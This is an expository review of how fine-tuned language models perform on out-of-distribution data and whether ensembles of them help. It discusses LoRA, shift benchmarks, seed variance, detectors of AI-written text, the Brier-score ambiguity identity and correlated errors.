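# Ensembles of fine-tuned language models compared with plain fine-tuning on out-of-distribution data

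## Fine-tuning, unseen data and the ways of combining models

An ensemble is a group of models with a rule for combining their outputs into one answer. A language model fine-tuned for a task on one collection of texts often does worse on texts of another kind. Combining several models that make mistakes on different texts may reduce this drop in performance. Whether it does, and by how much, depends heavily on where the models come from and which single model they are compared with.

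### Fine-tuning

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text, usually to predict missing words or the next word. Training produces a set of numbers called weights. RoBERTa-base, a model often used for classification, has about 125 million of them, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and a pretrained checkpoint not yet adapted to the task at hand is called a base model.

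Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a task by training it further on examples of that task. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5-large, a Google model with about 740 million weights, on 30,000 labelled Amazon product reviews to classify reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Training starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts them, batch by batch, to make the correct labels more probable. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, so the result is a separate model as large as the original. Plain fine-tuning means doing this once, with one base model, and using the resulting model on its own.

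Full copies get expensive when the model is large. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, exactly as it was and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer now uses

W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is much smaller than d or k.

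Training changes only A and B, which together make up the adapter. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. If d and k are both 1,024 and r is 8, the full matrix has 1,048,576 entries and the adapter has 16,384. On GPT-3, with r = 4 and adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer, Hu and colleagues cut the saved file from 350 GB to 35 MB. The base model and a hundred such adapters take up about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. Accuracy was about the same on data like the training data. On GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tasks, RoBERTa-large averaged 88.9 with full fine-tuning and 89.0 with LoRA. An ensemble with dozens of members from one base model therefore needs little extra storage, although each member still needs its own pass through the network for every input.

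### Data unlike the training data

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same process as the training data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, count data from any other distribution as out-of-distribution. The inputs may change (covariate shift), or the frequency of each label may change (label shift). Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, also list concept shift, where the link between input and label changes. For example, "unpredictable" is praise when it describes a thriller but a complaint when it describes a car's steering.

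The Amazon classifier's accuracy varied widely across datasets. It labelled 90.94% of held-out Amazon reviews correctly. On SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews, Yuan and colleagues measured 75.16%, a drop of nearly 16 points. Accuracy was 49.90% on tweets and 47.38% on DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote with a model in the loop to make them hard. Random guessing among three labels would get about 33%. But on IMDb, which also consists of film reviews, the classifier scored 92.69%. IMDb reviews are about twelve times as long as SST sentences and none of them is neutral, which probably makes the task easier.

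Researchers most often test a shift to a new source or domain, as in this example. The mix of labels can also change while the source stays the same. If a shop's reviews are mostly positive one year and a faulty product line brings many complaints the next, a classifier that has learned the old proportions will predict positive too often. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) documents this kind of change in real task datasets.

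The mix of subgroups can change too. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a small language model to detect toxic online comments, which they grouped by the demographic identity mentioned and by whether the comment was toxic. Accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% on the worst group. All the groups were present in the training data, though some had few examples. On Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict the star rating, from one to five, given by reviewers absent from the training data, accuracy was 71.9% on average and 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Some of such a gap is due to chance, since each reviewer contributes few reviews. In a similar experiment on Yelp reviews, the average was 71.5% and the 10th percentile was 56.0%, and Koh and colleagues calculated that chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 60.1%.

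Review classifiers degrade only modestly over time. Koh and colleagues trained a model on Amazon reviews up to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018, where it scored at most 1.1 points below a model trained on the later years. For Yelp, the largest gap was 3.1 points. Performance declines more on tasks tied to current events. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, it deteriorated fastest for predicting political affiliation and barely changed for predicting Yelp ratings. *Wild-Time* (2022) is a benchmark for this kind of shift, and performance drops measurably on all its datasets.

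The last kind of shift is towards harder items. *EnsemW2S* (2025) trains models on a dataset's easy questions and tests them on its hard ones, so the subject and format stay the same and only the difficulty changes.

Much of the evidence on text comes from three benchmarks. BOSS (Yuan and colleagues) covers sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, natural language inference, named entity recognition and question answering, with one in-distribution dataset and three out-of-distribution datasets for each task. GLUE-X (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the training data of eight GLUE tasks and adds 15 out-of-distribution test sets. For instance, a sentiment model trained on sentences from film reviews is tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. WILDS has ten datasets, most of them images or molecules, but it also includes toxic comments, Amazon reviews and a code-completion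 task.

Scores on these benchmarks do not estimate how much a typical shift lowers performance. Yuan and colleagues chose test sets that were dissimilar to the training data and on which the trained model lost most, which is why BOSS includes SST but not IMDb. Koh and colleagues likewise left out datasets where the shift did little damage. Yang and colleagues mostly took popular datasets with matching labels, and they still found an average loss of 20.05% of the in-distribution score across 21 pretrained models. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.18 to 74.62. Human annotators scored 81.3 on the same out-of-distribution data, so part of the fall probably comes from test sets that are harder or noisier.

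Separating the effect of a distribution shift from the difficulty of the new data takes an extra experiment, which Koh and colleagues ran. A model they trained on reviews from four categories of Amazon products scored 75.4% on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, shoes and jewellery. A model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on the same clothing test. The shift had therefore lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points, which the first comparison hid because clothing reviews are easier.

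### Members, pools and aggregators

Each model in an ensemble is called a member. Members are chosen from a larger set of models, called the pool, and an aggregator combines their outputs into one answer. Suppose three classifiers give a film review probabilities of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45 of being positive, with negative as the only alternative. A majority vote returns "negative", by two to one. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.60, which returns "positive". Another method, called stacking, trains a further model on the members' predictions to produce the final answer.

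Some authors define ensembles more broadly. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes routers, which send each query to one model before any model has answered, and methods that combine models token by token as they generate text. A classifier produces a single label, so an ensemble of classifiers normally combines its members' outputs after they have all finished. Merging, which the survey treats as a related but separate problem, combines the weights of several models into one new model, and only that model runs afterwards.

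Pools differ in how much their members have in common. Five fine-tuned versions of T5-large, trained on the product reviews and differing only in the random seed that sets the order of the data and any new starting weights, form a homogeneous ensemble because they share a base model. An ensemble of T5-large, RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-large, each fine-tuned once, is heterogeneous. Five versions of each of the three would make a hybrid pool. *Ensembling Finetuned Language Models for Text Classification* (Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues, 2024) provides a pool of stored predictions from five large fine-tuned models on six datasets, which anyone can use to test aggregators without training anything. Before the era of fine-tuned language models, *Pooling homogeneous ensembles to build heterogeneous ones* (2018) used an earlier form of the hybrid idea, combining ensembles that each contained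 one type of classifier.

The literature uses "homogeneous" and "heterogeneous" inconsistently. *Ensemble deep learning* (2021) and *A Survey on Ensemble Learning under the Era of Deep Learning* (2021) base the distinction on the learning algorithm, and one heterogeneous ensemble in the former combines boosted decision trees, a neural network and a logistic regression. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) calls an ensemble homogeneous when its members share an architecture and a training procedure. By that definition, two language models with the same design but separate pretraining runs would form a homogeneous ensemble, even though they are different base models. The difference matters because classifiers fine-tuned from one checkpoint inherit the same pretraining, including its gaps, while separately pretrained ones may not have the same gaps.

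Recent work on large language models uses "ensemble" in further senses. In *Mixture-of-Models* (2026), a homogeneous ensemble is three copies of one model that deliberate with each other. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) uses "self-ensemble" for repeated answers from a single model. *LLMBoost* (2025) calls an ensemble of two Llama models of different sizes "weakly heterogeneous".

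The term "ensemble" can also mislead, because it doesn't always mean averaging models. BOSS tests five methods for improving robustness, and the one it calls "model ensemble" performed worst, with accuracy on Amazon reviews falling from 90.94% to 50.72%. That method tries to remove known biases from a dataset by training a model alongside a second one that learns the shallow cues. Its poor result is therefore not evidence about averaging several ordinary fine-tuned classifiers.

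### Which single model to compare with

A reported gain from ensembling means little unless the reader knows the baseline, and four baselines are common. In an invented example, three classifiers fine-tuned on product reviews score 92%, 91% and 90% on product reviews, and 76%, 80% and 69% on film reviews. Their ensemble scores 93% on product reviews and 78% on film reviews.

| Single model | Product reviews | Film reviews | Ensemble's margin on film reviews |
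| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average member | 91 | 75 | +3 |
| Best member, chosen on product reviews | 92 | 76 | +2 |
| Best member, chosen in hindsight on film reviews | 91 | 80 | −2 |
| Larger model of equal cost | 93 | 79 | −1 |

With the same ensemble and the same test, two comparisons favour combining and two favour a single model.

In a mixed pool, the average member is the easiest of these baselines to beat. Adding a fourth classifier that gets 55% on film reviews lowers the average from 75% to 70%. If the ensemble stays at 78%, its margin over the average grows from 3 points to 8, even though its accuracy hasn't improved. This is mostly not a problem when the members differ only in their random seed, because the average member then performs roughly as well as plain fine-tuning would.

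Someone who has labelled product reviews but no labelled film reviews can choose a member only by its score on product reviews, so the second row is the relevant standard for them. That standard is often hard to beat. *RAL2M* (2026) reports that naive voting among large language models frequently improves only marginally on the strongest one.

Choosing the best member in hindsight requires labels from the new data. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, uses an especially strict version of this comparison. It picks the best member separately for each dataset, prompt and random seed. Real users could not do this, and the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck, so an ensemble that scores slightly lower may still be the best practical choice. An ensemble that scores higher has outperformed all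 of its members.

A single larger model is a relevant comparison because three members cost about three times as much to run as one, and the same budget might pay for one bigger network. Abe and colleagues made this comparison with image classifiers. They also tested whether ensembles have any effective robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted data beyond what their in-distribution accuracy predicts. Many papers compare an ensemble only with its own members. In *LLMBoost*, for example, an ensemble of two Llama models had an average commonsense score of 83.7, compared with 80.0 for its stronger member, which has 8 billion weights. The ensemble took 29% more time per token (0.049 seconds, up from 0.038), and the comparison does not show what a single model with the same running time would have scored.

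## How a single fine-tuned model behaves on unseen data

All of these comparisons depend on how well a single fine-tuned model performs on unseen data, which varies widely. Sometimes the model loses little or no accuracy. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on pairs of sentences from telephone conversations. Its accuracy was 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Pretraining seems to matter. On a sentence-similarity task, the performance of an LSTM, an older type of network, fell by over 35% when the kind of text changed, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. Larger versions of BERT did not have a smaller gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar data.

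But BERT can get almost every example wrong on the same task if the new sentences differ from the training data in a less obvious way.

### Cues that hold only in the training data

The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, the usual training set, a hypothesis made up of the premise's own words usually follows from it. A model can get many pairs right by checking for shared words, without working out who did what to whom. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. Fine-tuning only lowers the error on the training examples, so it does not favor understanding over a shortcut that works equally well on them.

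This shortcut probably still works when the genre changes, since people wrote the hypotheses for letters and for telephone conversations under the same instructions. It can fail on other data. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that annotators accidentally leave such patterns in many datasets, and that data from elsewhere are unlikely to contain them.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much the result of fine-tuning depends on the random seed. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, with the same pretrained weights and the same examples, changing only the seed. They tested each model on MNLI's development set, which is in-distribution, and on HANS, a dataset that includes many pairs on which the shortcuts give the wrong answer. The task in HANS is only to decide whether the hypothesis follows, so guessing would score 50%.

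The models performed similarly on MNLI. Their accuracies were between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average. The table shows accuracy on the HANS sentence pairs where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. The example sentences are invented.

| Premise and false hypothesis | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
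| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cook thanked the driver. → The driver thanked the cook. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The cook near the driver thanked the guest. → The guest thanked the driver. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The cook thanked the driver who the guest knew. → The driver thanked the guest. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The cook thanked the driver and the guest. → The driver thanked the guest. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
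| The cook was thanked by the driver. → The cook thanked the driver. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy across the 100 runs ranged from 0 to 66.2% on the simplest construction, where subject and object swap places, but every run failed on the passive sentences. When the shortcut gave the right answer, average accuracy was at least 96% in each of HANS's three groups of sentences.

HANS is an extreme test, since its designers aimed it at known weaknesses. But its results show a problem with fine-tuning a model several times and keeping the run with the best validation score. The 100 validation scores span only 1.2 points, so even if they were correlated with accuracy on the swapped sentences, they would be little help in telling a run near 0% from one near 66%. A few dozen labelled examples of the new data would help far more. Because accuracy on the new data varies so much between runs, a single run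 is also a poor baseline. If an ensemble beats one fine-tuned model by several points on shifted data, another seed might have done the same, so the fair comparison is with the average of several runs.

Recent work still finds that the random seed affects results, although the evidence is mostly not about shifted data. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 across five seeds on RTE, an inference task, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. Seeds also matter with LoRA. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed moved scores by about twice the sampling error of the 1,000-question benchmark, which was ±3.4 points. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the variation would be even greater if the pretraining seed changed too.

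### Changes to pretrained features

During fine-tuning, a model may lose useful features it had learned before, as well as pick up shortcuts. A base model has learned features from a huge range of text, and many of them are irrelevant to any one training set. For example, a classifier of product reviews may hardly need the features that help it recognise irony in film reviews. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights behind all these features to suit product reviews, and damage to the features those reviews don't use doesn't raise the training loss.

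The clearest measurements of such a loss come from image models. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked effective robustness after every pass through the training data. They defined it as

ρ = acc_out − β(acc_in),

where acc_in and acc_out are a model's accuracies on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. The function β gives the out-of-distribution accuracy that ordinary models with the same in-distribution accuracy reach, and Andreassen and colleagues estimated it from a large collection of such models. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% in distribution score 70% on the shifted data. A model with 80% and 74% then has an effective robustness of 4 points.

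The effective robustness of pretrained models was high midway through fine-tuning, then faded. By the end of training it had vanished on one shifted version of the ImageNet test, though some remained on two others. Accuracy on both the original and shifted data kept rising. In the example, the model might move from 80% on the original test and 74% on the shifted one to 90% and 82%. Ordinary models that score 90% on the original test also score 82% on the shifted one, so the model has lost its advantage over them. At their most robust, the pretrained models correctly classified 10% of the examples that every ordinary model got wrong, so their advantage came partly from getting different examples right. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve effective robustness at high accuracy, but none worked.

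In language models, the evidence for lost features is less direct. It comes mainly from experiments where staying close to the base model helps. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective to limit how far the model's output probabilities can drift. On mathematical, human-value and multimodal tasks, this method matched standard fine-tuning in distribution and beat it out of distribution. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones is another way to limit drift. The choice of training data can have a similar effect. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that models that handle images and text lost less performance on other benchmarks when the training answers came from the same model family than when they came from elsewhere.

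### Classification, generation and stance

Whether the untuned model is the better choice on shifted data depends on the task. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind GLUE-X, fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama-2-7b separately on five tasks. For each task, they trained on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples from one dataset and used two out-of-domain test sets. They compared the results with those of the original model, which they gave a few worked examples in the prompt.

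The fine-tuned models did worse than the original model on all four out-of-domain sets for the two generation tasks, writing summaries and questions, and more training data didn't help on most of these sets. The best fine-tuned models roughly equalled the original on sentiment classification and consistently beat it on paraphrase detection and natural language inference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the range of possible outputs explains the difference. A classifier chooses from the same few labels on old and new data, whereas a good summary of a peer review looks quite different from the one-sentence news summaries in the training set.

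In the same study, adding worked examples to the fine-tuning data produced models that moved less far from the original weights and did better than ordinary fine-tuning on out-of-domain generation. This fits the idea that drift harms out-of-domain performance, but the same method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on classification, so less drift is evidently not always better.

Fine-tuned models do not always classify unseen data well either. One example is stance classification, which means deciding whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a target. In *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification*, Cruickshank and Ng (2023) used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 7 to 20 billion weights on five Twitter datasets and tested them on a sixth, rotating until each of the six had been the test set. They measured performance with macro-F1, which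 combines precision and recall for each label and gives every label equal weight.

The fine-tuned model scored lower than its untuned version with the same prompt in 17 of the 24 pairs of model and dataset, and the average score fell from 0.41 to 0.36. The worst case was an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, whose score dropped from 0.64 to 0.19 on tweets about topics such as abortion and climate change. The experiment slightly favoured fine-tuning, because Cruickshank and Ng used the loss on the held-out dataset to decide when to stop training, which a real user could not do.

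Classification suffered here but not in the Llama-2 experiments, probably in part because the datasets define stance differently, as Cruickshank and Ng themselves suggest. In some, a tweet supports or denies a rumour, while in others it favours or opposes a politician. A model that learns the first meaning thoroughly may apply it where it doesn't belong. This difference in meaning is a concept shift, which is less of an issue for sentiment because "positive" means much the same in product and restaurant reviews. All four stance models had also already been through instruction or chat training, so they were harder to improve. Only Llama-2 7B Chat, the weakest of them before fine-tuning, improved on average, from 0.31 to 0.33.

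### Detectors of AI-written text

These experiments used small training sets and models that are now old. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers with plentiful training data. The study fully fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell human from machine text on four benchmarks: IntelLabs (academic peer reviews), MAGE (ten kinds of text and 27 text generators), FAID (student theses and paper abstracts) and MIRAGE (five kinds of text and 17 generators). When tested on the same benchmark they were trained on, these plain classifiers matched or beat most of the specialised detectors published with the benchmarks.

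They then tested each detector on the other benchmarks. The figures are the share of machine-written texts it caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts.

| Fine-tuned on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IntelLabs | **99.9%** | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | **80.1%** | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | **92.4%** | 37.5% |
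| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | **78.4%** |

The losses vary widely between benchmarks. Peer reviews are fairly easy for detectors trained elsewhere, while MAGE is almost impossible. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 output caught 19.7% on MAGE, more than any of the three new detectors trained on other benchmarks. The MAGE detector itself transferred well, catching 89.6% on a fifth benchmark, HC3, which contains early ChatGPT answers.

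Shen and colleagues also tried more varied training data, pooling three benchmarks and testing on the fourth. This time they measured how often a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one (0.5 is chance). The best pooled detector reached 0.997 on IntelLabs, 0.868 on MIRAGE, 0.828 on FAID and 0.610 on MAGE, while detectors trained on the benchmark itself reached at least 0.976. Pooling did better than the best single-source detector (chosen in hindsight on the test data) on IntelLabs and MIRAGE, but worse on FAID and MAGE.

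The detectors were also badly overconfident. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues trained on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested on the tenth. Across all ten rounds, the detector gave 60.4% of the human-written texts a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written. It still ranked most machine texts above most human ones, so a threshold suited to the new texts would have removed many of these false alarms, but setting that threshold requires labelled examples of the new texts. All the transfer experiments used a single seed, and McCoy and colleagues' results are a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

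Shen and colleagues recovered part of the loss with a two-member homogeneous ensemble. One member was the ordinary detector, and the other was a LoRA version adapted with ten human and ten machine texts from the held-out source. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the ordinary detector caught 58.8% of machine texts on average, the adapted one 62.5% and the ensemble 69.0%. The ensemble weighted the ordinary detector by 2|p − 0.5|, where p is that detector's probability, so the adapted one counted most when p was near 0.5. With fixed weights, the ensemble caught only 63.6%. The gain over both members is substantial, but it required labelled target data, and Shen and colleagues chose the weighting rule by comparing several on the same test texts, which probably inflates its score.

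### Stronger base models and better training data

RoBERTa can't detect machine text until it is trained to, but larger language models can do many tasks without fine-tuning, so they have less to gain from it. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared two sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's model family, with 0.6 and 4 billion weights. They listed the possible answers in the prompt and read off the probability the model gave each. They fine-tuned with LoRA on news topics, film-review sentiment, yes/no reading questions and school science questions, using 500 examples per task for the small model and 250 for the larger one. The fine-tuned figures are averages over three seeds.

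| Test data | 0.6B untuned | 0.6B fine-tuned | 4B untuned | 4B fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution | 73.3% | 78.5% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| Bank customers' requests, 77 options | 18.4% | 19.2% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Financial tweets, 20 topics | 27.6% | 38.2% | 60.2% | 59.5% |
| MMLU exam questions | 43.4% | 46.5% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| News topics with a very uneven label mix | 78.0% | 89.0% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
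| Training tasks with a near-duplicate wrong option added | 59.3% | 69.3% | 89.7% | 89.1% |
| Average of all nine shifted tests | 57.5% | 64.2% | 80.4% | 80.1% |

Fine-tuning raised the small model's average score under shift by 6.7 points and left the larger 4B model's essentially unchanged. The small model gained 4.8 points on the three sets from new domains, nearly all of it on financial tweets and MMLU, and 7.7 points on the other six, most of which are altered versions of the training tasks. The larger model barely improved in distribution either, so it had learned little that could help or hurt under shift. The result might be different with more than 250 examples per task. Fine-tuning also made both models' confidence more accurate under shift. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.289 to 0.126 for the small model and from 0.182 to 0.126 for the larger.

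Fine-tuning can help much more on unfamiliar tasks when the training data teach a transferable skill. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions that they had checked for correct answers. Qwen3-14B rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding benchmark and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Some of this gain may come from practice in answering questions, since the base models had no instruction training. But training on lower-quality solutions reduced the coding score to 20.4%, so such practice can't explain the whole gain.

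Training length also mattered. Scores outside mathematics often fell at first and recovered later, so a researcher who stopped after one pass through the data could conclude that fine-tuning does not transfer. Ren and colleagues measured accuracy itself, whereas Andreassen and colleagues measured an advantage over ordinary models, so their apparently opposite findings need not conflict. Ren and colleagues also saw performance drop broadly under a long schedule with a high, constant learning rate, and safety worsened even when reasoning improved. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) likewise argues that varied prompts and worked reasoning are enough for plain fine-tuning to generalise well.

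Ordinary task-specific fine-tuning still gives mixed results on recent models. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), LoRA training on 5,000 example pairs made Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B better at detecting false statements in the source dataset and in an outside Chinese one, but worse on English text and on records of AI agents' actions. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) concludes that large models grade other models' answers better without fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on data from another domain.

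The alternative to a small fine-tuned classifier is often a much larger untuned model. On data like the training data, the small classifier can score clearly higher. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports 79.7% for a 110-million-weight model at classifying violent events, against 65.9% for the best untuned commercial model. The untuned model can do better when the data change. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares small fine-tuned encoders with untuned systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, on ten social-media datasets in five languages. The best three untuned systems averaged about one point of macro-F1 below an encoder fine-tuned on the target dataset, and 8 to 15 points above encoders fine-tuned on a different one. Without labels from the target dataset, an ensemble of encoders would need to gain about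 8 to 15 points over a single encoder to match one untuned model.

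## Why combining outputs can reduce errors, and when it cannot

An ensemble's gain over a single fine-tuned model depends on how much its members disagree and how often they make the same mistakes. For the Brier score, a common measure of error, there is an exact formula for the gain over the average member.

### What averaging guarantees

The Brier score is the squared distance between a classifier's probabilities and the correct answer. Let f be the list of probabilities that an ensemble member gives to the labels, and y a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The member's score is ‖f − y‖², the sum of the squared differences. A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

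Now take M members with predictions f₁ to f_M and average prediction f̄. For each member i,

‖fᵢ − y‖² = ‖fᵢ − f̄‖² + ‖f̄ − y‖² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)·(f̄ − y).

The differences fᵢ − f̄ add up to zero across the members, so the last term disappears when we average over them. Rearranging gives

(average of ‖fᵢ − y‖²) − ‖f̄ − y‖² = average of ‖fᵢ − f̄‖².

For squared error, the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss equals the variance of the members' predictions. Variance is never negative, so the ensemble's loss is never higher than its members' average loss, and it is lower whenever their predictions differ. Abe and colleagues note that this relation holds for each individual example, so it still holds when the data shift.

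The three film-review classifiers from earlier, which gave probabilities of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45 of a positive review, illustrate this. Their average is 0.60.

| Brier score | If the review is positive | If the review is negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three members | 0.020, 0.605, 0.605 | 1.620, 0.405, 0.405 |
| Average of the members | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Ensemble | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Gain over the average | 0.09 | 0.09 |

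The gain is the same whichever label is correct, but in both cases at least one member did better than the ensemble. An ensemble beats its best member only if the variance is larger than the gap between the average loss and the best member's loss. If three members score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the variance has to exceed 0.10. Members that differ only in their random seed tend to have similar losses on familiar data, so the ensemble can beat the best of them with only a little disagreement. A mixed pool may have more disagreement, but also a larger gap.

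Krogh and Vedelsby proved this identity in 1994 for models that predict a number. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, warn that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. The identity requires a squared loss and a plain average. For log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, plain averaging also never does worse than the average member, but the size of the gain depends on which label is correct. Accuracy has no such guarantee, and Wood and colleagues show that disagreement can raise or lower it depending on the labels. They also advise against maximising disagreement for its own sake, because the gain can be smaller than the resulting loss in the members' own performance.

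### Correlated errors

The variance in the identity shrinks when members make similar errors. On a yes-or-no task, define a member's error on an example as its probability of "yes" minus the truth, which is 1 or 0. Suppose that each member's errors have variance s² across the examples and that the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the averaged error is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M²:

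(Ms² + M(M − 1)rs²) / M² = s²(r + (1 − r)/M).

With five members, this is 0.36s² if r is 0.2 and 0.84s² if r is 0.8. Adding members shrinks only the (1 − r)/M part. Fifty members would reduce these figures to 0.22s² and 0.80s², so at the higher correlation the first five members already provide most of the possible reduction. Adding one member with different errors would help more than adding many with similar errors.

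Averaging doesn't remove an error that all members make on every example. If complaints become more common and each classifier's probability of "positive" is now 0.1 too high on average, the ensemble's probability is also 0.1 too high on average.

### When most members are wrong

Suppose three members answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which makes 78.4%. On a shifted slice of the data where each member is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, so the vote is less accurate than any single member. With five members, the vote's accuracy would be even further from that of a single member in both cases, at 83.7% and 31.7%.

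An overall score can hide this. If a fifth of the test examples come from the shifted slice, the vote scores 69.8% overall and the average member scores 64.0%, so the ensemble looks like a clear improvement.

The Brier identity still holds on the shifted slice. If every member gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9, the average member's Brier score there is 0.98 and the ensemble's is 0.78. The ensemble scores better because it is less confident when it is wrong, even though its accuracy is 35.2%, compared with 40% for a single member. A paper that reports only Brier scores or log loss can therefore show an improvement when the ensemble gives fewer correct labels.

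The 50% threshold applies only when there are two labels. With three labels, if each member is right 40% of the time and picks each wrong label 30% of the time, a vote of three is right 42.4% of the time, with ties settled by chance.

A shift can both lower accuracy and raise the correlation between errors if the ensemble members rely on the same cue. For example, three classifiers might judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise by relying on the words the two share. On familiar data, each might be right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors. On new data, the cue might mislead them on 30% of pairs, and each would be right on only 10% of those.

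| | Familiar data | New data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of each member | 90% | 66% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 97.2% | 68.9% |
| Pairs on which two members disagree | 18% | 18% |

The benefit of voting drops from 7.2 points to 2.9, because the members now mostly fail on the same pairs. They disagree exactly as often as before, so a user without labels for the new data couldn't tell from the disagreement rate that anything had changed.

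In McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs, the average run was right on 19% of the sentences with subject and object swapped. A majority of the runs could therefore have been right on at most about 38% of those sentences, regardless of how the errors were distributed. Voting could not have helped on the passive sentences, because every run failed on them.

But shift can also make members less alike. Abe and colleagues found that when image classifiers differed only in their random seed, their predictions varied more on shifted data than on familiar data. By the Brier identity, the ensemble's gain over its average member was therefore also larger on shifted data, although the average member was worse there.

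### Different unreliable cues

Members are less likely to fail together if they rely on different cues. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2024) use this to explain why ensembles can do well on shifted data. They call a shortcut that may fail on new data a spurious cue.

One illustration is a classifier of dogs, cows and camels. In the training images, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. The animal's shape is a reliable cue, while its fur and the background are spurious. The test image shows a brown dog on grass. A model that uses shape and background scores dog 0.4, cow 0.6 and camel 0. A model that uses shape and fur scores dog 0.4, cow 0 and camel 0.6. Both models predict the wrong animal, but averaging their scores gives dog 0.4, cow 0.3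 and camel 0.3, so the combined prediction is correctly dog.

A majority vote would have failed here, since neither model's first choice was "dog". Averaging can correct an error that both models make only when there are at least three labels, because on a yes-or-no task, if both models give the correct answer a probability below 0.5, so does their average.

Lin and colleagues calculate the size of the effect in a simplified model where each cue adds one point to the label it indicates. Reliable cues always indicate the correct label. On shifted data, each spurious cue keeps its old meaning with probability 1 − p and otherwise indicates one of the three labels at random, so it indicates a particular wrong label with probability p/3.

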